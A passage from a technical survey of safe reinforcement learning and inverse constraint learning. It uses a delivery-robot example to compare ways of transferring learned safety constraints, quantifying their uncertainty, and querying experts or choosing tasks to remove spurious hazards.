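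An adjustable multiplier will eventually correct itself, but it may take a long time. The usual rule changes the multiplier in proportion to the difference between the cost and its limit. If the multiplier starts at 100, the step size is 0.01 and the cost stays 15 below the limit, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.15. Reaching 5 then takes more than 600 updates, and the agent is too cautious throughout.

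### Measuring and correcting the caution

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, measured a clear case of negative transfer. They trained agents on recorded data and then let them continue learning by interaction. In BallCircle, a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, an agent that kept its pre-trained policy, reward critic and cost critic did worse than one that started from scratch. Its cost stayed far below the limit, but its reward remained low. The training method changed while the task stayed the same, so this is evidence about carrying over a critic, not about moving to a new environment. Because the agent also kept its policy and reward critic, the cost critic may not be the only cause.

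Chen and colleagues trace much of the problem to how algorithms learn from recordings. Most recorded actions have no cost, so the cost critic estimates very low costs for familiar actions. The algorithm also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, to discourage guesses that the data can't support. Both effects keep the agent near the recorded behaviour, even when it could safely try something better.

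Their method, Marvel, corrects the critics before the agent starts interacting. It leaves the policy unchanged and re-estimates its reward and cost from the same recordings, this time without the extra penalty on unfamiliar actions. During interaction, a controller adjusts the multiplier quickly in response to cost violations. In BallCircle, Marvel found a policy with a much higher return within a few updates and kept to the cost limit. The correction tended to make the estimates for unfamiliar actions too optimistic, which Chen and colleagues consider useful for early exploration, but this optimism is less attractive where one mistake can destroy the robot.

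A critic can also keep learning in the target task. When Srinivasan and colleagues allowed this for the four-legged robot, it earned significantly higher reward at the faster speed, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, adjust the threshold instead. A teacher policy steps in when the immediate safety cost exceeds a threshold, which loosens if the student has been acting more safely lately. They report lower safety costs with competitive task efficiency.

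*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) attributes some of the excess caution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience. An agent that receives severe penalties early on may settle for a narrow range of safe behaviour and never find out what else it could do. The paper's method learns how safe each state is from the agent's whole history and gives the policy this information as an extra input. The information transferred well between tasks, even though it came from many different policies. Srinivasan and colleagues had found that such a mixture made a critic too pessimistic. A likely reason for the better result is that a policy can learn to ignore an input but can't override a mask.

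Transfer can even reduce over-conservatism. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, tested agents first trained on easier versions of a task. In one environment, agents trained directly on the hard version were too cautious and left much of the permitted cost unused, while agents transferred from safe training made better use of it. In another, all but one of the methods broke the cost limit after transfer, which the paper attributes to starting from policies trained without a constraint. These agents carried over whole policies, so the results don't isolate the effect of transferring a critic.

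Most of these corrections need experience in the target task, but the robot has to decide how to act before it has any. A critic's estimate of 0.3 for a new floor may mean that robots fall there three times in ten or that no robot has ever driven on anything like it, and the robot can't tell which from the estimate alone.

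## The view that the uncertainty should be carried over with the constraint

On the fourth view, the robot should carry over every constraint that fits the source task, preferably with a probability for each, and decide how cautiously to use them based on the target task. The delivery robot would enter the next building with three possible explanations for the danger on route A: the sign, the water, or both. If a slightly longer route avoids both signs and water, the robot would take it. If every route has one or the other, it can at least slow down and test the floor.

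The first two views are extreme cases of this one. A robot that obeys every candidate constraint, including those that close the storeroom, can only take route B, while a robot that obeys only the least restrictive candidate can use the storeroom. The best choice between these extremes depends on how much a delivery is worth and how bad a fall would be, and both can vary between buildings.

The main objection is that the probabilities depend on assumptions about the expert. If those assumptions are wrong, the probabilities the robot carries over will also be wrong, even though they look precise.

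### Noise and ignorance

A robot may have an estimated 30 per cent chance of falling on a new floor because the surface is slippery and causes a fall on 30 per cent of crossings, or because there is a 30 per cent probability that the floor is a material on which the robot always falls, and otherwise it never falls. The first crossing is equally risky in both cases. Over ten crossings, the chance of at least one fall is 97 per cent on the slippery floor but 30 per cent on the unknown one, because a single safe crossing shows that the unknown floor is safe.

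Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the dynamics, as on a slippery floor, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, as on an unfamiliar one. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. More data can remove only the epistemic uncertainty, so a robot that can distinguish the two can determine whether testing the floor is worthwhile.

### Keeping every constraint that fits

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, let a robot enter places that might be unsafe, weighing the risk of doing so. A robot restricted to places that are safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations may be unable to reach its goal, because those places can be few or disconnected.

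In a small example, a wide hall has a puddle that begins 2 metres from the left wall. The learner knows this edge exactly, because the expert curved around it as tightly as possible. The puddle's right edge could be anywhere between 3 and 8 metres from the same wall.

The learner first collects the candidates, each of which is a list of parameters (here, the positions of the two edges). A candidate fits if it makes every demonstration locally optimal, which the method checks with the KKT conditions. The algorithm finds the largest box of parameter values in which every candidate fits, removes that box, and repeats until nothing is left. If the forbidden region is a union of boxes, the algorithm provably finishes in a finite number of rounds and finds every candidate that fits.

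Chou and colleagues treat the demonstrations as equally likely under every candidate that fits them. The belief is therefore the prior with the candidates that don't fit removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. They use a uniform prior, so every right edge between 3 and 8 metres is equally probable.

The robot then looks for the cheapest path $\xi$ that is safe with a chosen probability:

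$$\min_{\xi}\ \text{cost}(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\xi\text{ is safe})\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Crossing the hall 7 metres from the wall is safe if the puddle ends before 7 metres, and the probability of that is $(7-3)/(8-3)=80$ per cent. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the robot may cross there, but with $\varepsilon=0$ it must go out to 8 metres. In harder problems, the algorithm searches for a path together with boxes of candidates under which that path is safe, and adds up the volumes of the boxes. It may miss a better path, but any path it returns meets the required probability. When the dynamics or constraints are too complicated for this, the method plans with a random sample of candidates, and its paths are no longer guaranteed to meet that probability.

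Finally, the robot revises its belief as it moves. If it finds water at 5 metres, the puddle must extend beyond that point, and the probability that the crossing at 7 metres is safe falls to 67 per cent. If it finds a dry floor there, the puddle must end before that point, and the crossing is certainly safe. The method also accepts vaguer evidence. If a robot arm senses only that some part of its hand has hit something, it rules out the candidates under which no part of the hand could have hit anything.

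In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. It had one demonstration to learn from and too little time to satisfy every candidate constraint. With this method, it averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that enforced sampled candidate constraints until no plan was possible averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden averaged 9.10.

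In another example, a quadrotor had to get through a maze after five demonstrations that revealed five obstacles but said little about their size. The average control effort was 1.28. It was 6.29 for an overly cautious planner that stayed where every candidate was safe, and 5.51 for one that explored too optimistically.

These comparisons favour the method because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints at random from the robot's own belief, which made its probabilities correct by design. In a new building, the true constraint may have a low or zero probability under that belief.

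The belief did leave something out in a third experiment, where a simulated robot arm reaching around a shelf bumped into a box that its constraint model didn't contain. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method switched to two boxes and planned again. The arm reached its goal after moving 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and the box model, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. A robot can therefore detect that its belief is missing something when no candidate fits the evidence. But the arm had to hit the box first, and learning that way would be too dangerous for a robot at an open stairwell.

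### Weighing constraints by how well they explain the expert

Instead of treating all the fitting constraints alike, a learner can give more weight to those that make the demonstrations more probable. Bayes' rule gives each candidate $\hat F$ the posterior probability

$$P(\hat F\mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)=\frac{P(\hat F)\prod_{i}P(\tau_i\mid\hat F)}{\sum_{F'}P(F')\prod_{i}P(\tau_i\mid F')},$$

where $P(\hat F)$ is its prior probability and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are the demonstrations. The likelihood $P(\tau_i\mid\hat F)$ usually comes from the maximum-entropy model of a noisy expert. Dimitris Papadimitriou, Usman Anwar and Daniel Brown used this approach in 2022 to infer hard constraints in problems with discrete states and actions. Their method doesn't need a model of the environment's dynamics.

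Suppose the delivery robot initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to a rule against signs and, independently, 10 per cent to a rule against water. The expert avoids route A, which rules out the case in which both are harmless. The probabilities are then 47 per cent for signs alone, 47 per cent for water alone and 5 per cent for both, so each feature has about a 53 per cent probability of being forbidden.

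If the robot now passes a sign on a dry floor and finds that doing so is safe, the probability that water is forbidden rises to 100 per cent. A robot that had carried over only the two averages, 53 per cent for signs and 53 per cent for water, could not draw this conclusion, because the averages don't include the fact that at least one of the two must be forbidden.

Many Bayesian methods pass on only an average constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that an average constraint is not guaranteed to be as strict as the true one. They add that other recent methods, including Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware constraint inference (2024), provide no measure of confidence in the constraint they learn.

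### Choosing a level of confidence

Subramanian and colleagues' method lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. It is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

In their example, $\phi$ is the share of people who would judge a driver's manoeuvre safe. The learner doesn't know $\phi$, so it represents its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. For a confidence of $\lambda$, it uses the value that $\phi$ exceeds with probability $\lambda$. With no data and a uniform distribution, that value is 0.10 at 90 per cent confidence. It rises to 0.79 after nine observations, all safe, and to 0.98 after 99. The constraint therefore starts strict and loosens as evidence accumulates.

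In the full method, a neural network compares each new trajectory with every expert trajectory and produces fractional counts of evidence for and against the new trajectory's safety. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept lower confidence.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks, with 50 runs each. At 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30 per cent on every robot except a pendulum that was difficult for all the methods. In a walking task at 80 per cent confidence, violations eventually fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward.

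The results show that the setting controls how cautious the robot is. They are weaker evidence that the stated confidence is correct, because a 70 per cent chance of having a strict enough constraint is not the same as a 30 per cent violation rate. If a constraint is too loose, the robot might violate the true one on every trip, or on none. A separate check compared the predicted safety of 500 simulated trajectories with their true status. The error was smaller than VICRL's in four tasks and similar in the pendulum task.

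The tests used each constraint only in the task where the method had learned it, so they don't show whether the confidence still holds in a different task. Subramanian and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes a known reward and an infallible expert, and that it can't guarantee a policy free of violations.

### A risk level for the new task

*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) tests transfer. Its method learns a distribution from demonstrations of several tasks, then sets how much weight to give the pessimistic end of that distribution in a new task.

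They measure pessimism by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that a trajectory is safe, about which the learner is itself uncertain. For a risk level $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{CVaR}_{\lambda}=\mathbb{E}\big[\zeta\mid\zeta\le q_{\lambda}\big],$$

where $q_{\lambda}$ is the value that cuts off the lowest share $\lambda$ of the distribution. At $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary average, and a lower $\lambda$ is more cautious.

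Suppose a robot has ten equally probable constraints and can go through a lobby or a courtyard. Eight of the constraints give the lobby a safety of 0.9, one gives it 0.5 and one gives it 0.1. All ten give the courtyard 0.75. If the robot compares average safety, it chooses the lobby, which averages 0.78. At a risk level of 0.2, it counts only the worst two of the ten values for each route, so the lobby's value is $(0.5+0.1)/2=0.3$ and the robot chooses the courtyard. The robot can use either criterion with the same stored distribution, without learning the constraint again.

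During training, DIAL draws a new risk level at random for each update to make the distribution useful at many levels. It also trains a policy to visit as many different states as the constraint allows, which gives the agent a head start in new tasks. In the target task, it keeps the distribution fixed and tries several risk levels in a grid search to pick one. Yoo and Seo chose 0.1 for a robot that moved among randomly placed hazards and 0.5 for everything else.

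The experiment compared DIAL with two other methods. One infers a constraint for each source task and averages the constraints, and the other does the same with rewards. The safety requirements stayed the same, but the reward was new. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost.

| Target task | Cost limit | Averaged rewards | Averaged constraints | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 0.5 | 74.2 / 4.26 | 36.2 / 0.64 | 92.9 / 0.41 |
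| Balance a pole on a cart | 5 | 695 / 99.4 | 694 / 86.1 | 693 / 3.66 |
| Go around a fixed hazard | 10 | 215 / 98.7 | 210 / 74.7 | 213 / 4.32 |
| Reach goals among random hazards | 25 | 13.3 / 34.3 | 7.1 / 27.5 | 10.6 / 20.3 |

Only DIAL stayed within the cost limit, and it did so in all four tasks. The averaged constraints were not simply too cautious, because they led to higher cost than DIAL in every task and less than half the reward in the hill task.

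In a driving simulation, DIAL learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to reach a new destination through aggressive traffic. Its reward rose and its violations fell as the number of demonstrations grew. CoCoRL, the method that allows only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, did slightly better with few demonstrations but hardly improved with more. DIAL's car still failed to reach its destination in about a fifth of cases, which Yoo and Seo attribute to traffic jams and collisions among the other cars.

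These results are encouraging for transfer to a new reward. They don't show how much of the gain came from carrying over uncertainty, because DIAL also carried over an exploration policy that the averaged constraints lacked. A comparison with the same system at a fixed risk level of 1 would have helped separate the two effects. The experiments also didn't include an agent without transferred knowledge, so they can't measure negative transfer.

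The driving test also left out the confusion between signs and water. The researchers gave the learner the four features that mattered, such as speed and the distance to the car ahead, and it had to learn only their limits.

The width of DIAL's distribution is also ambiguous, because Yoo and Seo use it to capture both differences in how much risk the experts accept and uncertainty from limited data. If ten experts disagree about a safe following distance, the distribution may be wide even when the learner has estimated each expert's preference exactly, and further testing would not narrow it.

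The grid search is also difficult in practice because it requires trials in the target task or a good simulation of it. Yoo and Seo acknowledge that a badly chosen level can make the agent too conservative or too optimistic, and suggest adjusting it automatically.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

The storeroom shows how a posterior can mislead. Suppose the robot already knows that route A is forbidden and starts with a 10 per cent probability that route C is forbidden too. It assumes an expert with the noise of the maximum-entropy model at $\beta=1$. If C is open, such an expert takes B on 95.3 per cent of trips, and if C is closed, it always takes B. After $n$ trips along B, the probability that C is forbidden is

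$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.953^{\,n}},$$

which is 23 per cent after 20 trips and 93 per cent after 100.

If the expert is optimal, the trips provide no evidence about C, and the probability should have stayed at 10 per cent. Suppose delivering a parcel to the storeroom gives a reward of 5 and entering a forbidden room gives a penalty of 20. The robot should then go if the probability that the storeroom is forbidden is below 25 per cent. It delivers the parcel after 20 demonstrations but refuses after 100, although none of the extra 80 went near the storeroom.

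The error is hard to notice because the robot seems to have become more certain. Changing the confidence level doesn't correct it, since the method calculates confidence from the same model of the expert. The posterior also has no safeguard like Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule.

One reply is to use the likelihood of Chou and colleagues, which makes the demonstrations equally probable under every constraint for which they are optimal. When applied to whole routes, this likelihood keeps the probability of C at 10 per cent after any number of trips. But if the expert really is noisy, this learner ignores evidence, because the expert's absence from the storeroom is then informative.

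Another approach is to ask people for a different kind of evidence. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from which groups of demonstrations a person prefers, and how strongly. It reports more accurate inference than earlier methods. If one group contained safe trips through the storeroom and the other contained dangerous ones, the person's ranking would be direct evidence about the constraint. But the method still needs a model of how people choose, so it replaces an assumption about how experts drive with one about how people judge demonstrations.

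The learner can also treat the expert's rationality as unknown and infer it along with the constraint. Suppose it initially considers $\beta=1$ and $\beta=3$ equally likely. After 100 trips along B, the probability that C is forbidden is then 18 per cent instead of 93, because the trips are almost as likely with a careful expert and an open storeroom as with a closed storeroom. After 1,000 trips it is still only 20 per cent. The result depends on which values of $\beta$ the learner considers, though. If it considers only careless experts, it again becomes too confident that C is forbidden.

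Since trips along B can't show how rational the expert is, the learner needs to watch the expert choose between routes that the learner already knows are safe. If the expert picks a good route over one worth 3 less in all 100 such choices, $\beta=1$ becomes very unlikely. Together with the 100 trips along B, these choices bring the probability that the storeroom is forbidden back to about 10 per cent.

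## Whether demonstrations of more tasks, or questions to the expert, remove spurious hazards

A single parcel delivery to the storeroom shows that the expert's path there is safe, which a hundred trips along B could not show. This holds even if the expert is careless, as long as they never break the constraint.

The delivery doesn't show whether the sign or the water rules out route A, and neither would any other task in the source building. Demonstrating more tasks there can remove a spurious hazard that was learned because nobody had a reason to visit a place, but not one that was learned because two features always occur together.

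### One constraint for many tasks

Kim and colleagues extend inverse constraint learning to several tasks at once. The tasks share an environment and a constraint, and each has its own known reward. The method is a game between one player that chooses the constraint and a separate policy for each task. In every round, each policy learns to collect as much of its own reward as the current constraint allows. The constraint player then compares the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ with the experts $\pi_E^1,\dots,\pi_E^K$ and looks for a cost function $c$ that makes

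$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^k,c)-J(\pi_E^k,c)\big]$$

as large as possible, where $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. It also takes earlier rounds into account, so that the constraint doesn't swing from one extreme to another.

The constraint becomes stricter in places that the learned policies visit and the experts don't. In the theoretical version, it must also give every expert a total cost of at most 0. Suppose the delivery robot learns from both the ordinary trip and the storeroom parcel. The constraint has to forbid something on A, which only the learner uses, but if costs are never negative, it can't forbid the expert's path through the storeroom.

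If the ordinary trip is the only task demonstrated, the constraint player has an incentive to forbid entry to the storeroom, because the learner's policy occasionally goes in and the expert never does. The policy goes in because many reinforcement-learning algorithms reward varied behaviour.

### Ten goals in a maze

Kim and colleagues tested this on AntMaze, in which the Ant robot walks through a simulated maze. They let Ant walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goals along the right-hand side, and Ant started from one of two places on the left. The learner had demonstrations of all ten tasks but never interacted with the real walls.

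A constraint learned from one task included walls that were not in the maze and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The constraint learned from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. After one round, the policies already matched the experts' reward and cost, averaged over the ten tasks and three runs.

Those averages are weak evidence of transfer, because the learner had seen demonstrations of every task in the test. A constraint that included nonexistent walls away from the ten experts' routes would have done as well. The recovered map is better evidence because an agent with a new goal could also use it, but the experiment didn't include an eleventh goal.

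Kim and colleagues also learned a separate constraint for each goal and combined the ten by averaging them or taking the highest value at each point. Neither method produced a usable map. The paper doesn't explain this in detail, but the training procedure may explain why. They fit a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1, using a target of 1 for the learner's steps and −1 for the expert's. At a place with $\ell$ learner steps and $e$ expert steps, the best fit is $(\ell-e)/(\ell+e)$, or 0 if that is negative.

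Suppose that only the expert for goal 3 uses one doorway, taking 100 steps there, and that each of the ten learners takes 20 steps there. Nine of the separate constraints give the doorway a value of 1, and the one for goal 3 gives it 0, so the average is 0.9 and the maximum is 1. Kim and colleagues counted a cell as a wall if its value was above 0.5, so both the average and the maximum close a doorway that an expert has shown to be safe. A single network trained on all the data, with 200 learner steps and 100 expert steps in the doorway, gives it a value of 0.33, which leaves it open.

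Taking the lowest of the ten values would also open the doorway, but it would open real walls as well. If a learner had no reason to walk through a particular wall, it provides no evidence against that wall, and its constraint might give the wall a value of 0. Pooling the data reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them. In the doorway example, more than 300 learner steps would push the pooled value above 0.5 and close the doorway again.

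Demonstrations of one task are sometimes enough. In two other tests, Ant had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a line. Kim and colleagues limited the learner to constraints that were linear functions of speed or of position, and it recovered the correct constraint almost exactly from a single task. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

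### How many tasks are enough

Recovering the constraint exactly takes demonstrations from many different experts. Kim and colleagues treat a policy's occupancy measure as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The policy's total cost is the sum of these coordinates weighted by the unknown costs, so policies that exactly reach the cost limit lie on a flat surface whose tilt depends on those costs. Their Lemma 3.2 requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a maze with 100 cells and four possible moves in each. Each expert must be optimal for its own reward and earn less than it could without the constraint, and no expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'.

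The lemma's formula uses only the differences between experts. Every occupancy measure adds up to the same number, so a cost that is equal everywhere fits those differences as well as the true cost does. The learner can rule out that solution by also requiring each expert's total cost to be 0. The lemma also requires every expert to take every possible action at least occasionally. Under a hard constraint, such an expert would sometimes take a forbidden action, so the lemma doesn't cover the delivery robot.

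Kim and colleagues argue that exact recovery is too strong a goal anyway, because the constraint needs to be right only where rewards lead the agent. They therefore prove a guarantee about average performance on tasks drawn independently from one distribution. Suppose the learner chooses among a finite number $|\mathcal F|$ of candidate constraints, which include the true one, and costs lie between 0 and 1. To estimate every candidate's average difference between learner and expert to within $\varepsilon$ per step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their argument requires

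$$K\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

tasks. For 1,000 candidates, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95 per cent, that is about 2,100 tasks. A million candidates would need only about 3,500, since the number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A smaller error is much more expensive, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks.

Their Theorem 3.5 uses this estimate to guarantee that at least one of the constraints found during training leads to an average cost at most $3\varepsilon$ per step above the experts', plus an error that shrinks with further training, and to an average reward at most $2\varepsilon$ per step below theirs. By this bound, limiting the excess cost from sampling tasks to 0.03 per step takes about 212,000 tasks. The bound is a worst case, and ten tasks were enough for a good map of the maze. But the guarantee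 for ten tasks is too loose to be useful, so the theorem doesn't explain that success.

The guarantee covers the average over the distribution of tasks, so it doesn't protect the robot on every task. If one delivery in a thousand goes to the roof and the robot falls on every such delivery, that adds only 0.001 falls per delivery to the average. The learner may also never see a roof delivery, since there is a 61 per cent chance that a sample of 500 deliveries includes none. If the robot's next owner sends it to the roof every day, the tasks come from a different distribution and the guarantee no longer applies. DIAL, which also learns from several tasks, can use a more cautious risk level for roof deliveries, but it still needs some evidence about roofs.

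### Experts with different aims

Shah and colleagues' method, which marked unvisited cells as forbidden along with the water, doesn't require known rewards. It requires the number of kinds of expert, but not a record of which expert made each trip.

Their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, starts with a guess about each kind of expert's preferences. It then calculates the probability that each trip came from each kind, re-estimates the preferences using those probabilities, and adds forbidden cells that make all the trips more likely. It repeats these steps several times. A cell can become forbidden only if no expert of any kind has visited it, so a grass lover's trip can clear a cell that rock lovers avoid.

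On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's mean squared error was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong cell out of 25. Two earlier methods that assume a single kind of expert had errors of 0.25 and 0.36, equivalent to about six and nine wrong cells.

However, most of that improvement doesn't seem to come from distinguishing the experts. Shah and colleagues repeated the inference 50 times with their method restricted to a single set of preferences, and its average error was also 0.027. With two sets it was 0.023, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. When the method used one set, 14 per cent of the cells it forbade were safe, compared with 13 per cent when it used two. Modelling two kinds of expert explained the trips significantly better but removed few spurious hazards.

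Giving the experts different aims had little chance to help remove spurious hazards in this experiment, because both kinds of expert started in the top left corner and finished in the bottom right, and so had little reason to visit the other corners. The ten goals in AntMaze spread the experts more widely. More demonstrations did reduce the share of safe cells that the method forbade, while a larger grid with the same 20 demonstrations slightly increased it.

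### Letting the learner choose the task

Waiting for suitable tasks is slow. If a building has 20 rooms and each task sends the expert to one at random, the expert needs about 72 tasks on average to visit every room. A learner that could choose the destinations would need 20 tasks.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) analyse how much it helps a learner to choose the tasks it sees demonstrated. A person brings the same general preferences, including safety concerns, to every task, and each task adds a known reward. The learner has to infer the general preferences, which assign each state a value between −1 and 1. These values are rewards rather than constraints, but a strongly negative one can represent a hazard.

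If the learner can design any task, it can find the values by binary search. It builds an environment where the expert can either stay in a state or move to a reference state with value 0, and it varies the added reward for staying. Suppose standing on a wet floor has a value of −0.6. The expert leaves when the added reward is 0 or 0.5 and stays when it is 0.75, so the value lies between −0.75 and −0.5. Seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01. The same seven tasks work for every state, because the expert's policy specifies what it would do in each one. The number of demonstrations therefore grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, regardless of the number of states.

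The search is this efficient only if the robot can rebuild its surroundings so that every patch of floor offers the same simple choice, which few learners can do. The search also assumes that enough reward can outweigh any hazard, since the expert accepts any state for a reward above 1. An expert with a hard constraint would refuse however large the reward.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner can't choose, even if an adversary picks them. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner represents the preferences that are still possible as an ellipsoid and acts as if the centre were correct. Each demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then encloses the rest in a new, smaller one. With $d$ unknown values,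 it makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 101 mistakes with three unknown values and about 1,060 with ten. No algorithm can do better in the worst case than a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Unlike Kim and colleagues' average, this bound covers rare tasks and tasks unlike the earlier ones. A delivery to the roof may cause a mistake, but that mistake counts towards a fixed limit on the total. However, a person has to check every proposal. In a more practical version, the person watches the robot's actual trips and demonstrates from the point where it went wrong, but by then the robot may already have fallen on the wet floor.

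The learner may also never learn the person's preferences. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration indefinitely without making another mistake or learning anything new. A robot in the source building could work for years without having to decide between signs and water.

### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot can also ask a person directly. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh study a robot that has a list of things it might change, such as the position of a box, but doesn't know which changes its user would accept. It treats every unknown change as forbidden until the user allows it. This avoids missed hazards among the listed changes but creates many spurious ones, so the robot asks questions to remove the ones that matter.

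In their example, a robot must turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet. Two slower paths each require opening a door and moving one of two boxes, and an even slower one requires only opening the door. The room also has a third box and further doors that the robot never needs to change, whatever the user allows, so it doesn't ask about them. The algorithm finds the relevant questions by computing the best policy for different combinations of allowed and forbidden changes and recording what each policy would change.

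If the user has time for only a few questions, the algorithm chooses the set of questions with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most reward the robot could lose by not having asked a different set of the same size. Suppose the robot can ask only one question, and the carpet path is worth 10, the door path 5, and a long detour that changes nothing 2. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids dirtying it but would have allowed the door. The robot then gets 2 instead of 5, a regret of 3. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids that but would have allowed the carpet. The robot then gets 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8, so it should ask about the carpet.

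The detour gives that robot a safe fallback. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that initially has no policy it knows to be safe. It asks one question at a time and tries to minimize the average number of questions it needs to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

To apply one of their examples to the delivery robot, suppose both routes to an office pass through the same doorway, after which one crosses a mat and the other crosses a cable. The robot puts the probability that it is allowed through the doorway at 50 per cent, and over the mat and the cable at 60 per cent each. Asking about the doorway first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Asking about the mat first takes 2.24, even though the answer is more likely to be yes. The 2020 algorithm looks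 for questions like the one about the doorway, which would either open a route or rule out several.

A robot with a learned constraint could use the same approach to ask only about suspected hazards that keep it from earning a reward. For example, it would ask whether the storeroom is dangerous only when someone wanted a parcel from there.

These methods depend on the robot having the right features and the person understanding them. A robot with a single feature for "wet floor with a sign" can't ask about signs alone. The 2018 method also assumes that an answer about one feature gives no information about another, so it would still treat water as unknown after the user said signs were harmless.

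### Choosing a building that separates the features

A result by Amin and colleagues on learning in a fixed environment shows why new rewards alone can't separate the penalty for signs from the penalty for water. Let $x_{\text{sign}}$ be the discounted time that a policy spends near signs and $x_{\text{water}}$ the discounted time it spends on water. In the source building, these are equal for every policy. Raising the penalty for signs and lowering the penalty for water by the same amount therefore leaves every policy's total value unchanged, so no demonstration there can reveal how the penalty is divided between them.

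Amin and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the preferences if the available policies vary in every combination of features. The less they vary in some combination, the lower the guaranteed accuracy. For example, if a building has only a few unmarked puddles, the robot can learn the difference in principle, but the guaranteed accuracy is low.

The robot could instead choose where to watch the expert. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can select from a fixed set of environments with different dynamics but the same unknown reward. It first collects demonstrations from every environment to form a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly selects the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. After the first round, the loss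 from using the learned reward in any of those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing the environments didn't help when they all revealed the same information about the reward, and helped most when some were much more informative than others.

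The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the other places were worth the same to it. The learner can infer this because Villin and colleagues assume a noisy expert with a known temperature. A perfect optimiser with nothing to gain might stand still, and the learner would find out much less.

The advantage also held in environments that the learner could not choose. When the learner chose among ten varied environments for 100 demonstrations, its largest loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.126 without the warm-up and 0.136 with it. The largest loss was 0.196 when the learner took the ten in turn and 0.244 when it used only one. But Villin and colleagues also prove that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, the resulting error can persist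 no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

Villin and colleagues studied rewards and didn't test constraints, but the delivery robot's problem has the same structure, and a few well-chosen demonstrations would solve it. Suppose the robot can ask the expert to drive through a building where a sign stands on a dry floor along the best route. If the expert drives past the sign, signs are harmless, so the water on route A must be forbidden. If the expert takes a worse route to avoid the sign, signs are forbidden, but water may be forbidden too. The robot then needs a second demonstration with an unmarked puddle on the best route. With the earlier probabilities of 47 per cent for signs alone, 47 per cent for water alone and 5 per cent for both, the robot needs about 1.5 demonstrations on average.

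## Whether the constraint must be kept separate from the reward

Once the delivery robot has learned that wet floors are forbidden, it can store this as a constraint separate from the reward, or it can subtract 3 from the reward of any route that crosses water. Either way, it takes route B in the source building, because the constraint rules out route A and the subtraction lowers A's reward from 10 to 7, below B's 8. The subtraction is simpler to learn, but the demonstrations show only that it must exceed 2, and an amount that is large enough in this building may be too small in the next.

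### The case for a single correction

Methods like that of Kim and colleagues solve three nested problems, one each for the cost function $c$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy $\pi$:

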